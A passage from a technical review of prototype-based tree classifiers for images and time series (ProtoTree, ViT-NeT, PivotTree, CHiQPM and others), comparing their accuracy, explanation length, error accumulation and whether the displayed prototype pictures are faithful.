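Choosing one leaf was more accurate than averaging with either kind of weight, so committing to a single path doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The evidence that it improves accuracy is weak, however, because the results in the table span 0.63 points, or about 37 test photographs, and ProtoTree's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across training runs.

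The tree's contribution to accuracy is similarly small. Lao and colleagues got 91.66% when they trained only the backbone's classifier and 91.61% when they trained and tested on the tree's answer alone. Combining the two added roughly 0.4 points. The tree's path therefore shows a reader only one of the two components behind the combined prediction.

### ST-Tree: prototypes for time series

A multivariate time series records several measurements at once, such as the signals from two electrodes on a patient's chest. *ST-Tree with Interpretability for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adapts the ViT-NeT design to such data. The model groups every four neighboring time steps into a patch and processes the patches with a Swin transformer. A three-layer tree then routes the series at each node by how closely its best-matching part resembles that node's prototype.

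Each node shows a segment of a recorded curve instead of a crop from a photograph. For a heart recording, a reader can see which segments the tree compared and in what order. As in ViT-NeT, attention modules alter the patches between nodes, every leaf contributes to the output, and each leaf adds the transformer's own class scores to those from its path.

Across ten public datasets, ST-Tree's average accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 78.3% for the next best method and 73.9% for ST-Tree without its tree. That looks like a much larger benefit than the tree brought on birds, but most of it comes from three datasets with few test examples:

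| Dataset | Test series | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of hand movements, from brain signals | 74 | 27 | 41 |
| Atrial fibrillation, from heart signals | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Standing, walking or jumping, from heart signals | 15 | 6 | 8 |

These 17 additional correct answers account for about three quarters of the five-point gain, because the average weights every dataset equally. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the handwritten digits (3,498 test series) and by one point on the spoken digits (2,199 test series).

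The extra layers may also matter more than the comparisons with prototypes. When Du and colleagues removed the attention modules but kept the tree, average accuracy fell to 76.1%, only 2.2 points above the version with no tree.

### PivotTree: real cases as split points

Cascione, Setzu and Guidotti introduced PivotTree in *Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection for Decision-Making Models* (2024). It is a tree that compares an input with whole training cases, called pivots. Cascione, Setzu and colleagues added nodes with two pivots and forests of many trees in *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (July 2026).

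For images, PivotTree uses a pretrained network to turn each picture into a fixed vector, here of 512 numbers. It trains no network of its own. The algorithm computes the similarity between every pair of training cases, then builds a hard decision tree in the usual way. At each node, it treats similarity to a given training case as a feature and tries cases from each class with possible thresholds.

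Here is one such choice with invented similarities for three tanagers and three cardinals:

| Training photograph | Similarity to tanager A | Similarity to tanager B |
|---|---|---|
| Tanager A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tanager B | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Tanager C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cardinal A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cardinal B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cardinal C | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With tanager A as the pivot, a threshold of 0.55 puts all the tanagers on one side and all the cardinals on the other. No threshold does this for tanager B, because cardinal A resembles it more than the other two tanagers do. Its best threshold, 0.45, leaves one cardinal among the tanagers. Information gain, the usual measure of how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class, is 1 bit for tanager A and 0.46 bits for tanager B, so the algorithm ranks tanager A higher.

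It also considers the most typical case of each class, the one with the highest total similarity to the rest of its class at that node. It adds the best split among all these candidates to the tree and repeats the procedure on each side, to a maximum depth of four.

ProtoTree learns a free vector and then projects it onto a real patch, while PivotTree uses real cases as pivots. PivotTree has fewer options at each node because it can't place a pivot between two cases, even if the ideal split point lies there. But it needs no projection, and the case shown at a node is exactly the one that defined the split. Its branches are hard from the start, so there is no soft version of the tree from which the displayed path could differ.

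Whole examples give vaguer explanations than parts, however. In one tree for CIFAR-10, an image is labeled "airplane" if it is similar enough to particular images of a ship, a deer and another airplane, in turn. The path doesn't show what an airplane has in common with a deer. The similarity could come from a shared background or from something in the 512 numbers that has no name.

The thresholds are also hard to judge by eye. Proximity trees avoid them by giving each node two pivots from different classes and sending the input to the more similar one. One such tree for CIFAR-10 classifies an image as a ship if it resembles a certain automobile more than a certain airplane, and then a certain ship more than a second automobile. A person can make these comparisons without having to interpret a similarity score such as 0.73.

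Cascione and colleagues tested these methods on 45 datasets of tables, images, time series and text. They limited every model except the forests to 20 pivots. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of each class that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1, all datasets | F1, images | Pivots used for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PivotTree, one pivot per node | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7 |
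| Proximity tree | 0.71 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.72 | 0.70 | n/a |
| Nearest neighbors, using similarities to pivots | 0.79 | 0.93 | 15 |
| Nearest neighbors, original features | 0.79 | 0.94 | n/a |
| Forest of 100 proximity trees | 0.75 | 0.93 | n/a |

The trees are as accurate as ordinary decision trees and offer examples instead of unreadable features. On images, they are far less accurate than nearest neighbors, a flat method that copies the label of the most similar training cases. Nearest neighbors also did well when it described each image by its similarities to the pivots, so most of the loss comes from fitting those similarities into a shallow tree rather than from the pivots themselves.

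The distance measure explains part of the gap. Proximity trees with about 15 pivots reached an F1 of 0.87 on images when they used cosine distance instead of straight-line distance. Willard and colleagues also found that cosine similarity improved flat ProtoPNets.

A forest closes the gap too, but a reader would have to follow as many as 400 decisions, each involving two pivots. Cascione and colleagues tried to shrink the forests by keeping only single splits that divide the data fairly evenly. For proximity forests, this still left an average of 181 splits and lowered the overall F1 from 0.75 to 0.72.

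On photographs of mouth lesions with three possible diagnoses, a tree with six pivots reached an F1 of 0.774, almost eight points below the 0.851 of the convolutional network that supplied its features. The tree reduces the decision to a few comparisons with past patients, but it still depends on that network to determine which patients count as similar.

### CHiQPM: a hierarchy for each image

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) obtains a hierarchy without training a tree. It is a flat classifier with very few connections. It starts from a trained ResNet-50, whose last layer has 2,048 features, and solves an optimization problem that selects 50 of them and assigns exactly five to each class. Further training then adapts the features to their classes. A class's score is the sum of its five features' activations, so 200 bird species need 1,000 connections instead of 409,600.

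None of these features is tied to a training example, so they aren't prototypes. A heat map shows where a feature responds in the photograph, and a person has to work out what it detects. Many species are easy to contrast because the optimization makes similar ones share four of their five features. In a version with three features per class, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird differ only in a feature for the red eye.

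The hierarchy comes from sorting. For each class, CHiQPM lists the class's features in order of their activation in the photograph, and then checks how many of the top features match those of the predicted class, in the same order. This example uses invented activations for a bronzed cowbird whose eye is barely visible:

| Class | Features, strongest first | Score | Top features shared with the prediction |
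|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed cowbird | Black neck 4.0, dark belly 3.0, red eye 0.3 | 7.3 | 3 |
| Shiny cowbird | Black neck 4.0, dark belly 3.0, glossy wing 0.2 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Fish crow | Black neck 4.0, dark belly 3.0, heavy bill 0.1 | 7.1 | 2 |
| Red-winged blackbird | Black neck 4.0, pointed bill 0.5, red shoulder 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Scarlet tanager | Black wing 2.0, pale bill 0.4, red chest 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

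Four classes share the first feature with the predicted class, the bronzed cowbird. Three share the first two features, and only the bronzed cowbird has all three. The photograph gives strong evidence that the bird is black with a dark belly, but hardly any for choosing among the last three candidates, so the sensible answer may be a set of species.

### Where to stop

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such sets so that they contain the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs separate calibration photographs with known labels. The method measures how badly the correct class fits each of these photographs, and sets a cutoff that 90% of the correct classes meet. The set for a new photograph contains every class that meets the cutoff. The 90% guarantee holds on average for photographs drawn from the same source as the calibration photographs, but not necessarily for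 each species.

CHiQPM first finds the deepest level of the hierarchy at which the sets would contain the correct class often enough on the calibration photographs. Suppose this is level two, which leaves both cowbirds and the fish crow. CHiQPM then narrows the set using the next feature of each class. With a cutoff of 0.15, the shiny cowbird (0.2) stays and the fish crow (0.1) drops out, so the answer is "bronzed or shiny cowbird". In the full model with five features, the features shared below the chosen level also count.

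Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the average size of these sets on CUB with a standard conformal method, THR, which picks classes by their individual scores and ignores the hierarchy:

| Required share of sets with the correct species | Species per set, CHiQPM | Species per set, THR |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 92.5% | 2.94 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 9.05 | 2.41 |

At 88% or 90%, keeping to the hierarchy has little downside, and the sets are easier to understand because their members share visible features. At 95%, CHiQPM has to use a broader level of the hierarchy, and its sets grow to nine species. A birdwatcher would probably prefer THR's two or three candidates, even if they look less alike.

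CHiQPM keeps much of what makes a tree attractive. Its explanation is a short, ordered list of features that many species share, and it can stop at a group of similar birds. HPnet can also stop early, but only at predefined classes. CHiQPM also avoids a weakness of hard routing. It picks the species from the full sum before building the hierarchy, so a poor match near the top can't send the bird down the wrong branch.

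But CHiQPM's hierarchy plays no part in choosing the top species, and it changes from photograph to photograph. If the dark belly had an activation of 4.1 instead of 3.0, it would move ahead of the black neck. The red-winged blackbird would then no longer share the first feature, although the bird and the prediction would be the same. A person can print the table of features for all 200 species, but not one tree that applies to every bird. CHiQPM also uses only positive evidence, so a missing feature can't count in favor of a species as it can in ProtoTree.

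### Accuracy on CUB

Backbones differ so much that accuracies are best read in groups:

| Classifier | Type | Backbone | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No explanation | Swin-B | 91.2% |
| ViT-NeT | Soft prototype tree | Swin-B | 91.6% |
| ViTree | Single-path tree of patches | Swin-B | 92.0% |
| Plain network | No explanation | ResNet-50 | 86.6% |
| CHiQPM | Sparse flat features | ResNet-50 | 85.3% |
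| PIP-Net | Flat prototypes | ResNet-50 | 82.0% |
| ProtoPool | Flat prototypes shared by classes | ResNet-50 | 79.4% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Flat prototypes | ResNet-50 | 88.0% |
| ProtoPNet tuned by Willard and colleagues | Flat prototypes | ResNet-50 | 86.4% |
| ProtoTree | Soft prototype tree | ResNet-50 | 82.2% |

Lao and colleagues report the Swin-B figures and the ST-ProtoPNet figure. Norrenbrock and colleagues report the figures for CHiQPM, PIP-Net, ProtoPool and the plain ResNet-50.

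Replacing the plain ResNet-50 with the plain Swin-B raises accuracy by 4.6 points without any tree. Image size probably contributes to accuracy too. The guide to the published *ViT NeT* code includes a configuration for images 448 pixels wide, which have four times as many pixels as ProtoPNet's 224-by-224 inputs, and Lao and colleagues prepared their images the same way. The code also starts from a Swin transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection than the usual ImageNet.

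Even a shared backbone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *ProtoSolo* lists ST-ProtoPNet at 83.6%, 4.4 points below the figure in the table, so the training setup can matter more than the choice between a tree and a flat score. ProtoTree and the model tuned by Willard and colleagues also benefited from pretraining on iNaturalist.

Most results reported for flat prototype networks in 2025 and 2026 lie between 79% and 84%, including the 81.57% in *Diverse by Design*. Better-tuned or better-pretrained models reach 86% to 88%. Papers from 2025 still cite ProtoTree's 82.2% as the figure for a prototype tree. The tree designs above 91% get nearly all of that accuracy from the transformer, which flat models can use too. For example, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) builds a flat classifier on a transformer,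 with prototypes made of several parts that can shift to fit the image. PivotTree has no comparable number because the bird dataset in its 2026 tests has only two classes.

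## Tree depth, explanation length and accumulated error

Depth, path length and the total number of prototypes are different measures of a tree's size, so a tree can be small by one and large by another. A bird ProtoTree trained at height 9 has a depth of 9. After pruning, it contains about 202 prototypes, and its paths for the test photographs range from 3 to 9 decisions, with an average of 8.3. The pruned car trees have slightly fewer prototypes but a wider range of path lengths, from 4 to 11 decisions, with an average of 8.6.

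### How deep a tree has to be

A binary tree of depth h has at most 2^h leaves, so the 200 bird species need at least 8 levels. This minimum grows slowly with the number of classes, to 10 levels for 1,000 classes and 14 for 10,000.

The number of prototypes grows much faster. ProtoTree starts training with 2^h − 1 prototypes, so each extra level roughly doubles the number. A tree of height 20 would start with more than a million. At 256 numbers each, they would add about 268 million parameters, eleven times as many as a whole ProtoTree of height 8, including its image network.

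Nauta and colleagues trained trees at five heights. The accuracies are averages over five runs, after pruning and projection:

| Height | Prototypes before pruning | Prototypes after pruning, CUB | Accuracy, CUB | Prototypes after pruning, Cars | Accuracy, Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 127 | 41.8% | 127 | 53.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 200 | 81.0% | 195 | 85.0% |
| 9 | 511 | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 85.6% |
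| 10 | 1,023 | 203 | 82.0% | 196 | 86.1% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 207 | 82.4% | 195 | 86.6% |

A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves, too few for the 200 bird species. If each leaf can predict only one species, accuracy can't exceed about 64%. The bird trees reached only 41.8%, so the shortage seems to have also lowered accuracy on species other than the 72 left without a leaf.

On CUB, accuracy levels off at height 9, and differences beyond that height are smaller than the variation between training runs. On the car dataset, accuracy keeps rising by about half a point per level. Nauta and colleagues suggest that car types have fewer parts in common, so a lopsided tree with fewer shared prototypes suits them better. A greater starting height allows such a tree to form, and pruning then removes the surplus. The extra height therefore requires more computation during training and can lengthen some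 paths, but it hardly changes the final number of prototypes.

The average path in the bird trees is close to the minimum. The measured average is 8.3 decisions, and a binary tree with one leaf for each of 200 equally common species must average at least 7.7. A tree with four branches per node would need only four levels, since 4^4 is 256. But each node would probably need several prototypes, so the reader might not have fewer comparisons to check.

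### Nine prototypes or 2,000?

Nauta and colleagues argue that a user has to analyze 2,000 prototypes to understand one ProtoPNet prediction on CUB, but at most 9 in a ProtoTree with hard routing. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global explanations, which cover the whole model. The comparison is uneven because it sets a local explanation from ProtoTree, the 9 prototypes, against ProtoPNet's global explanation, the 2,000.

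ProtoPNet's usual local explanation includes only the predicted class's prototypes. Chen and colleagues, for example, explain the red-bellied woodpecker's score with that species' 10 prototypes, since the others barely affect it. A reader tracing the winning score therefore checks 10 comparisons in ProtoPNet and about 8 in ProtoTree.

The gap in explanation length widens when the reader asks why the model didn't choose another species. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the flat model needs a second score sheet, for a total of 20 comparisons. Checking all 199 rivals takes all 2,000 comparisons. For a ProtoTree, Nauta and Seifert suggest going up from the leaf to the node where the other outcome would have led to the rival. If the rival has only one leaf, a single node separates the two birds, and the eight or so decisions on the path rule out every other species.

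A flat model doesn't always need all 2,000 comparisons to rule out the other species, though. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) introduced a way to find smaller sets of facts that guarantee a prediction. In one version, the explanation lists the highest similarities in order, so the reader knows that no unlisted prototype has a higher similarity than the last one listed.

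The following example uses invented similarities for a scarlet tanager and the same weights of 1 and 0 as the first tanager score sheet.

| Prototype, highest similarity first | Similarity | Tanager's total is at least | Cardinal's total is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager's red chest | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Cardinal's red chest | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Tanager's black wing | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Cardinal's pointed crest | 0.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

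After two rows, the cardinal could still win, because its crest prototype might also have a similarity of 3.5. The winner is certain after the third row, so the reader doesn't need the fourth.

*Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to prototype models that use other similarity measures. The paper notes that ProtoPNet explanations usually list a fixed number of prototypes, equal to the number per class, although the number needed for a guarantee isn't known in advance. In the example, the usual number would be two, which isn't enough.

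In a ProtoTree with hard routing, photographs with the same outcomes at the same nodes reach the same leaf, so nine outcomes are always enough to determine the leaf. A "no match" outcome is harder to check than a match, because it means that none of the 49 latent patches came close enough to the prototype, whereas a match involves only one place in the photograph.

The fair comparison therefore depends on the question:

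| Question | Prototypes to check in a hard ProtoTree | Prototypes to check in ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| What supports the predicted species? | 8.3 on average, at most 9 | 10 |
| Why not one particular other species? | 1, if that species has one leaf | 20 |
| Why not any other species? | 8.3 on average, at most 9 | Up to 2,000 |
| What does the whole model contain? | About 202 | 2,000 |

Some of these figures are different for newer flat models. The smaller model tuned by Willard and colleagues has only 253 prototypes in total, and CHiQPM gives each species five features, fewer than the number of decisions on an average ProtoTree path.

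Ensembles also weaken the tree's advantage of shorter local explanations. Five bird trees use about 42 decisions for an average photograph and at most 45, while three ProtoPNets have only 30 prototypes for the predicted species. The tree ensemble is still much smaller overall.

Using few prototypes doesn't guarantee a clear explanation. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a classifier that detects whether a picture contains a sun or a dog. A single prototype could respond to both, but two separate prototypes would be easier to understand. Even a short path can be too long for some purposes. Nauta and Seifert mention a user study in which participants saw only the last two prototypes of each ProtoTree path, to reduce their workload.

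### How errors accumulate

If a species has only one leaf, a tree with hard routing has to make every decision on the way to it correctly. Suppose each decision is right with probability p, independently of the others. A path of n decisions is then entirely right with probability pⁿ:

| Probability that each decision is right | 3 decisions | 8 decisions | 25 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 78% |
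| 95% | 86% | 66% | 28% |
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 7% |

With eight decisions, a drop in reliability from 99% to 95% per node lowers the chance that every decision is correct by 26 percentage points. ProtoTree's greedy path gives the right label for 82.07% of the bird photographs, which by the same formula corresponds to a reliability of roughly 97.6% per decision over 8.3 decisions.

HPnet's accuracy fell to 36% on the bird taxonomy, whose longest path matches the last column of the table. Long paths can't be the only reason, since a version of HComP-Net reached 82% on the same taxonomy.

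Hard routing can't undo a wrong branch near the root. For example, if a twig hides a scarlet tanager's chest, the three-label tree from the introduction to decision trees finds no red chest and labels the bird a black tern without checking its wings.

A flat classifier can recover from the same mistake. If the twig reduces the red chest's contribution in the first tanager score sheet from 4.0 to 0.2, the tanager still wins, 3.2 points to 1.5. But errors are easier to trace in a tree. As Nauta and colleagues note, a person can go through the decisions and find the node responsible.

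Real trees can do better than the table suggests, partly because errors tend to occur in the same photographs. For example, if a tree makes eight decisions on each of 100 photographs, with a 5% error rate at every decision, independent errors would leave about 66 paths correct. If the same five blurred photographs caused all the errors, 95 paths would be correct. If each decision failed on a different five photographs, only 60 would be.

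A photograph sent down the wrong branch can also be classified correctly if that branch has another leaf for the same species. A tree might have one leaf for tanagers with a visible red chest and another for those whose chest is hidden. This can rarely happen in the pruned bird trees, because they have close to one leaf per species.

Soft routing can also correct for a routing mistake, as in the hummingbird example, but it makes the trained bird trees only 0.13 points more accurate than following the greedy path.

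### Evidence from vision-language models

Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, measured how much sequential decisions hurt performance in a related kind of tree. They tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. For each of four datasets, a language model generated a decision tree of questions, such as what shape a traffic sign has, and a person then reviewed and refined it.

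The vision-language model answered one question at a time and received the full image with each question. Each answer determined the next question, and the model couldn't return to an earlier one. In the direct method used for comparison, the model received the image and a list of all the classes and chose one class.

The tree did worse in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, by 3.9 to 65.1 percentage points. Of the three models, GPT-4o did best with the trees, and the next table gives its results. The fourth column is pⁿ, calculated from the two columns before it.

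| Dataset | Questions per image | Correct answers per question | Accuracy predicted by pⁿ | Accuracy with the tree | Accuracy with direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3.6 | 72.8% | 32% | 57.7% | 71.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.5 | 63.2% | 33% | 34.6% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 89.7% | 69% | 76.0% | 87.9% |
| MSCOCO, everyday objects | 6.3 | 89.3% | 49% | 46.7% | 72.8% |

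The predictions are rough because the number of questions is an average over all three models, and the share of correct answers comes from a smaller test in which GPT-4o answered only the questions on the correct path. Even so, the formula comes close for digits and everyday objects. It greatly underestimates performance on traffic signs, perhaps because the smaller test gave rare signs as much weight as common ones.

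The digits had the shortest paths but the largest loss, so the difficulty of the questions mattered more than their number. Models often had the needed knowledge but failed to apply it to the image. When Mesabah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of the class instead of the picture, its answers were 9.5 points more accurate on average. Some paths also failed because the software couldn't interpret a reply, but correcting for this recovered less than five points on any dataset.

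*Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025), from an earlier version of the project, reported the same disadvantage for trees and listed penalties related to depth among the causes. The 2026 analysis of 123 nodes did not find a stable effect of depth. Deeper nodes were less accurate in three of the trees but more accurate in the traffic-sign tree. However, this result concerns the difficulty of individual nodes. Even if every decision is equally easy, a path with eight decisions has more chances to fail than one with three.

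A more consistent pattern was that nodes were less accurate when they divided the remaining classes evenly. Even splits averaged 81.6% accuracy, and lopsided ones 88.2%. Even splits keep paths short, so there may be a trade-off between short paths and easy decisions. At these rates, eight even decisions would carry about the same risk of error as 13 lopsided ones. Mesabah and colleagues call the association weak and warn that it comes from only four trees.

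The size of the losses probably doesn't carry over to prototype trees. The vision-language models weren't trained on these trees and had to answer a verbal question at each node. A ProtoTree node instead measures a distance, and training adjusts both the prototypes and the image network to improve the tree's decisions. ProtoTree was no less accurate than a flat ProtoPNet with the same backbone and pretraining. The tests also used models from 2024, GPT-4o and a LLaMA model, so newer ones might answer more reliably.

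The risk of an irreversible early mistake does carry over. Mesabah and colleagues suggest keeping several branches open through soft scoring, or letting the model backtrack when its confidence is low. ProtoTree's soft routing already keeps several branches open.

### Tests that the prediction doesn't need

A path can also be longer than necessary because some of its tests make no difference to the label. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found such redundant tests in most of the trees they examined. The following invented tree has three nodes and sorts birds into waterbirds and land birds:

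1. Does the bird have webbed feet? If so, it is a waterbird. Otherwise, go to the next test.
2. Does it have a broad, flat bill? If so, it is a waterbird. Otherwise, go to the next test.
3. Does it have long legs? If so, it is a waterbird. Otherwise, it is a land bird.

A heron has long legs but neither webbed feet nor a flat bill, so its path contains all three tests. Only the last, for long legs, matters, because this tree labels every long-legged bird a waterbird. The full path is even misleading, because it lists the absence of webbed feet as a step towards "waterbird", although a heron with webbed feet would get the same label.

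To find redundant tests, an algorithm removes each test on the path in turn and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every other label. For the heron, it can remove the first and second tests, because only birds without long legs can reach "land bird", but it has to keep the third. The procedure takes very little computing time for ordinary decision trees.

Building a better tree doesn't always remove redundant tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* for labels that require at least one of several features, as in the waterbird example. With m features, any tree that always gives the right label has a path with m tests, one of which is enough to determine the label, regardless of the order of the tests. Izza et al. also examined published trees from algorithms designed to produce the smallest possible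 trees. Between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant tests, and in one case two of the five tests on a path were enough.

A test on a path can be redundant only if at least two leaves have the same label. If a ProtoTree has exactly one leaf per species, every test is necessary, because without it the photograph could take the other branch, where every leaf names a different species. The pruned bird trees come close to having one leaf per species. Redundant tests are more likely in the insect trees of Bahng and colleagues, which have 1,024 leaves for 516 species, or in a PivotTree that uses six pivots to choose among three diagnoses.

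Even with one leaf per species, a test can be unnecessary if its prototype is almost the same as an earlier one. Suppose two prototypes on a path are 0.2 apart, and a latent patch lies 0.1 from the first. The patch is then at most 0.3 from the second, so the right weight there is at least 0.74. The greedy path must therefore go right at the second node, and the test adds a step to the explanation without affecting the result.

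## Whether a node tests what its picture shows

An explanation can list every decision on a path and still mislead, because a reader sees photographs while the nodes compare vectors of 256 numbers. Nauta and colleagues call the displayed ProtoTree a faithful explanation because its nodes route images with the same latent patches that the pictures represent. That claim needs three premises:

1. The vector that a node uses for routing is the latent patch of the training photograph shown at the node.
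2. The cropped picture shows the pixels that produced this latent patch.
3. A person who looks at the picture recognizes the feature that makes other photographs match it.

### The vector behind the picture

Projection guarantees the first premise by replacing each prototype with the latent patch of a training photograph. ProtoTree projects its prototypes after all other training, so no later update to the network can make a prototype differ from its patch.

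The average distance of 0.002 between a bird prototype and its nearest patch therefore measures how much projection alters the trained tree, not whether a node tests what its picture shows. Some prototypes move much farther than average. In car trees of height 9, the mean distance was 0.0027 but the standard deviation was 0.0626. A move of 0.06 can change a branch weight by up to six percentage points, yet average accuracy stayed at 85.586%.

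In some later trees, a node's picture does not show exactly what the node tests. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that ViT-NeT omits projection, so a node's picture can only show something similar to the prototype. They add that ViT-NeT's extra layers prevent latent patches from being traced back to pixels.

### The pixels behind the vector

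To draw a picture, ProtoTree finds the best match in the 7-by-7 grid, sets the other 48 similarities to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Each location then corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*). This procedure assumes that the vector at a location describes the pixels in the matching square.

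Nothing in the network guarantees that a node tests what its picture shows. Carmichael and colleagues give the example of a network that swaps the rows and columns of its grid. In a ProtoTree, this swap would change which parts of the photographs the pictures show but leave every prediction unchanged, because a node uses the smallest of the 49 distances wherever it occurs. They also report that in most networks used for prototype models, every latent patch depends on every pixel of the image. Many of those pixels may have almost no influence, so the practical question is how much influence the displayed ones have.

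Xu-Darme and colleagues measured this for ProtoTree with a deletion test:

1. They ranked the pixels of a photograph by their supposed importance for a match.
2. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels, in steps of 0.1% of the image up to 2%, which is about one square of the grid.
3. After each step, they ran the photograph through the network again and recorded how much of the original similarity remained at the same location.

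If the ranking is right, the similarity should fall quickly. The test compared ProtoTree's own pictures with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over ten noisy copies of the photograph. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the score back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed to it. A random ranking served as the baseline. The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained, so lower is better.

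| Ranking of pixels | Birds, prototypes | Birds, test photographs | Cars, prototypes | Cars, test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree's own pictures | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrads | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| PRP | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Blacking out the pixels in ProtoTree's pictures reduced similarity hardly more than blacking out random ones. Even blacking out the pixels that PRP ranked highest left most of the similarity intact, partly because ProtoTree's matches depend on a larger area than the test removed. With PRP's ranking, about 7% of the image, or roughly three and a half grid squares, had to be removed before a prototype's similarity fell below a fifth of its original value. For a ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone, less than 2% was enough. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes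 respond to less detailed features because all the classes share the same prototypes.

ProtoPNet's pictures scored better on birds, at 0.39 for prototypes and 0.71 for test photographs. But Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird, which makes a picture less likely to leave out the important pixels. On cars, ProtoPNet scored 0.88 for test photographs, close to ProtoTree's 0.91, so flat models such as ProtoPNet have the problem too.

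### Pictures that miss the bird

In a second test, Xu-Darme and colleagues used CUB's outlines of the birds to find pictures that mostly show background, defined as those where less than 5% of the picture overlapped the bird. This was true of 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures dropped to 0.5%, leaving only one such prototype.

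*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, illustrates the difference with a match between two photographs. ProtoTree's pictures show a tree branch in each, so a reader would conclude that the model compares branches. PRP also highlights parts of the birds. The researchers say that ProtoTree's pictures give a false sense of bias, because they suggest a fault that the model may not have.

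But the 0.5% doesn't prove that the matches ignore the background, because a picture passes the test with only 5% of its area on the bird. The other 95% could be foliage.

To fix this, the researchers draw the pictures with PRP or SmoothGrads, which requires only computing time and leaves the trained tree and its predictions unchanged. Other remedies change the model. Carmichael and colleagues restrict the network so that each latent patch can depend only on a limited region, and then display exactly that region. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, run each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalize differences between the two sets of similarities.

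Sacha and colleagues also propose a stricter test than deletion, in which an algorithm searches for small changes to the pixels outside the displayed box that weaken the match as much as possible. In one of their examples, the similarity fell by 75% although the box stayed the same. Because the search looks for the worst case, it shows that outside pixels can control a match but doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary photographs.

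### Transformers spread information further

The most recent measurements concern vision transformers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests flat part and prototype models by passing each displayed region through the network without the rest of the photograph. On CUB, this reduced the accuracy of a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone from 82.9% to 42.6%, and that of ProtoViT, another flat prototype model, from 82.5% to 0.7%. Retraining the last layers under the same restriction raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to only 54.3%.

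The researchers also covered displayed regions in the photographs themselves with a plain color, blur or noise. ProtoPNet still assigned a covered region 76% to 87% of its original evidence, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

These experiments include no tree, and the results don't carry over directly to ProtoTree's convolutional network, where information spreads less freely. They give more reason for concern about ViT-NeT. The study also suggests that a model can rely on local evidence without losing much accuracy. Its own flat model reaches 91.9% on CUB when it encodes every part separately and 92.6% when it can share information between parts.

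### What a person sees in the picture

Even an accurately placed picture can leave unclear which of its properties matters. Nauta and colleagues show a path for a tree swallow, which has a white chest, where the sixth prototype could match either the chest or a curved branch. They suggest adding a note on whether color or shape mattered most. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce another ProtoTree path where all the matches score between 0.960 and 0.993, although the paired patches look different to a person. By ProtoTree's formula, those scores mean distances of only 0.007 to 0.041, so the paired patches have nearly identical vectors.

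Part purity measures one aspect of this mismatch on a larger scale. Here it is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching squares that contain the same body part. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) compared it across several models in *PIP-Net*, counting left and right eyes as the same part. The table shows the averages for test photographs of birds.

| Model | Backbone | Prototypes | Part purity |
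|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 202 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-50 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 731 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 495 | 0.93 |

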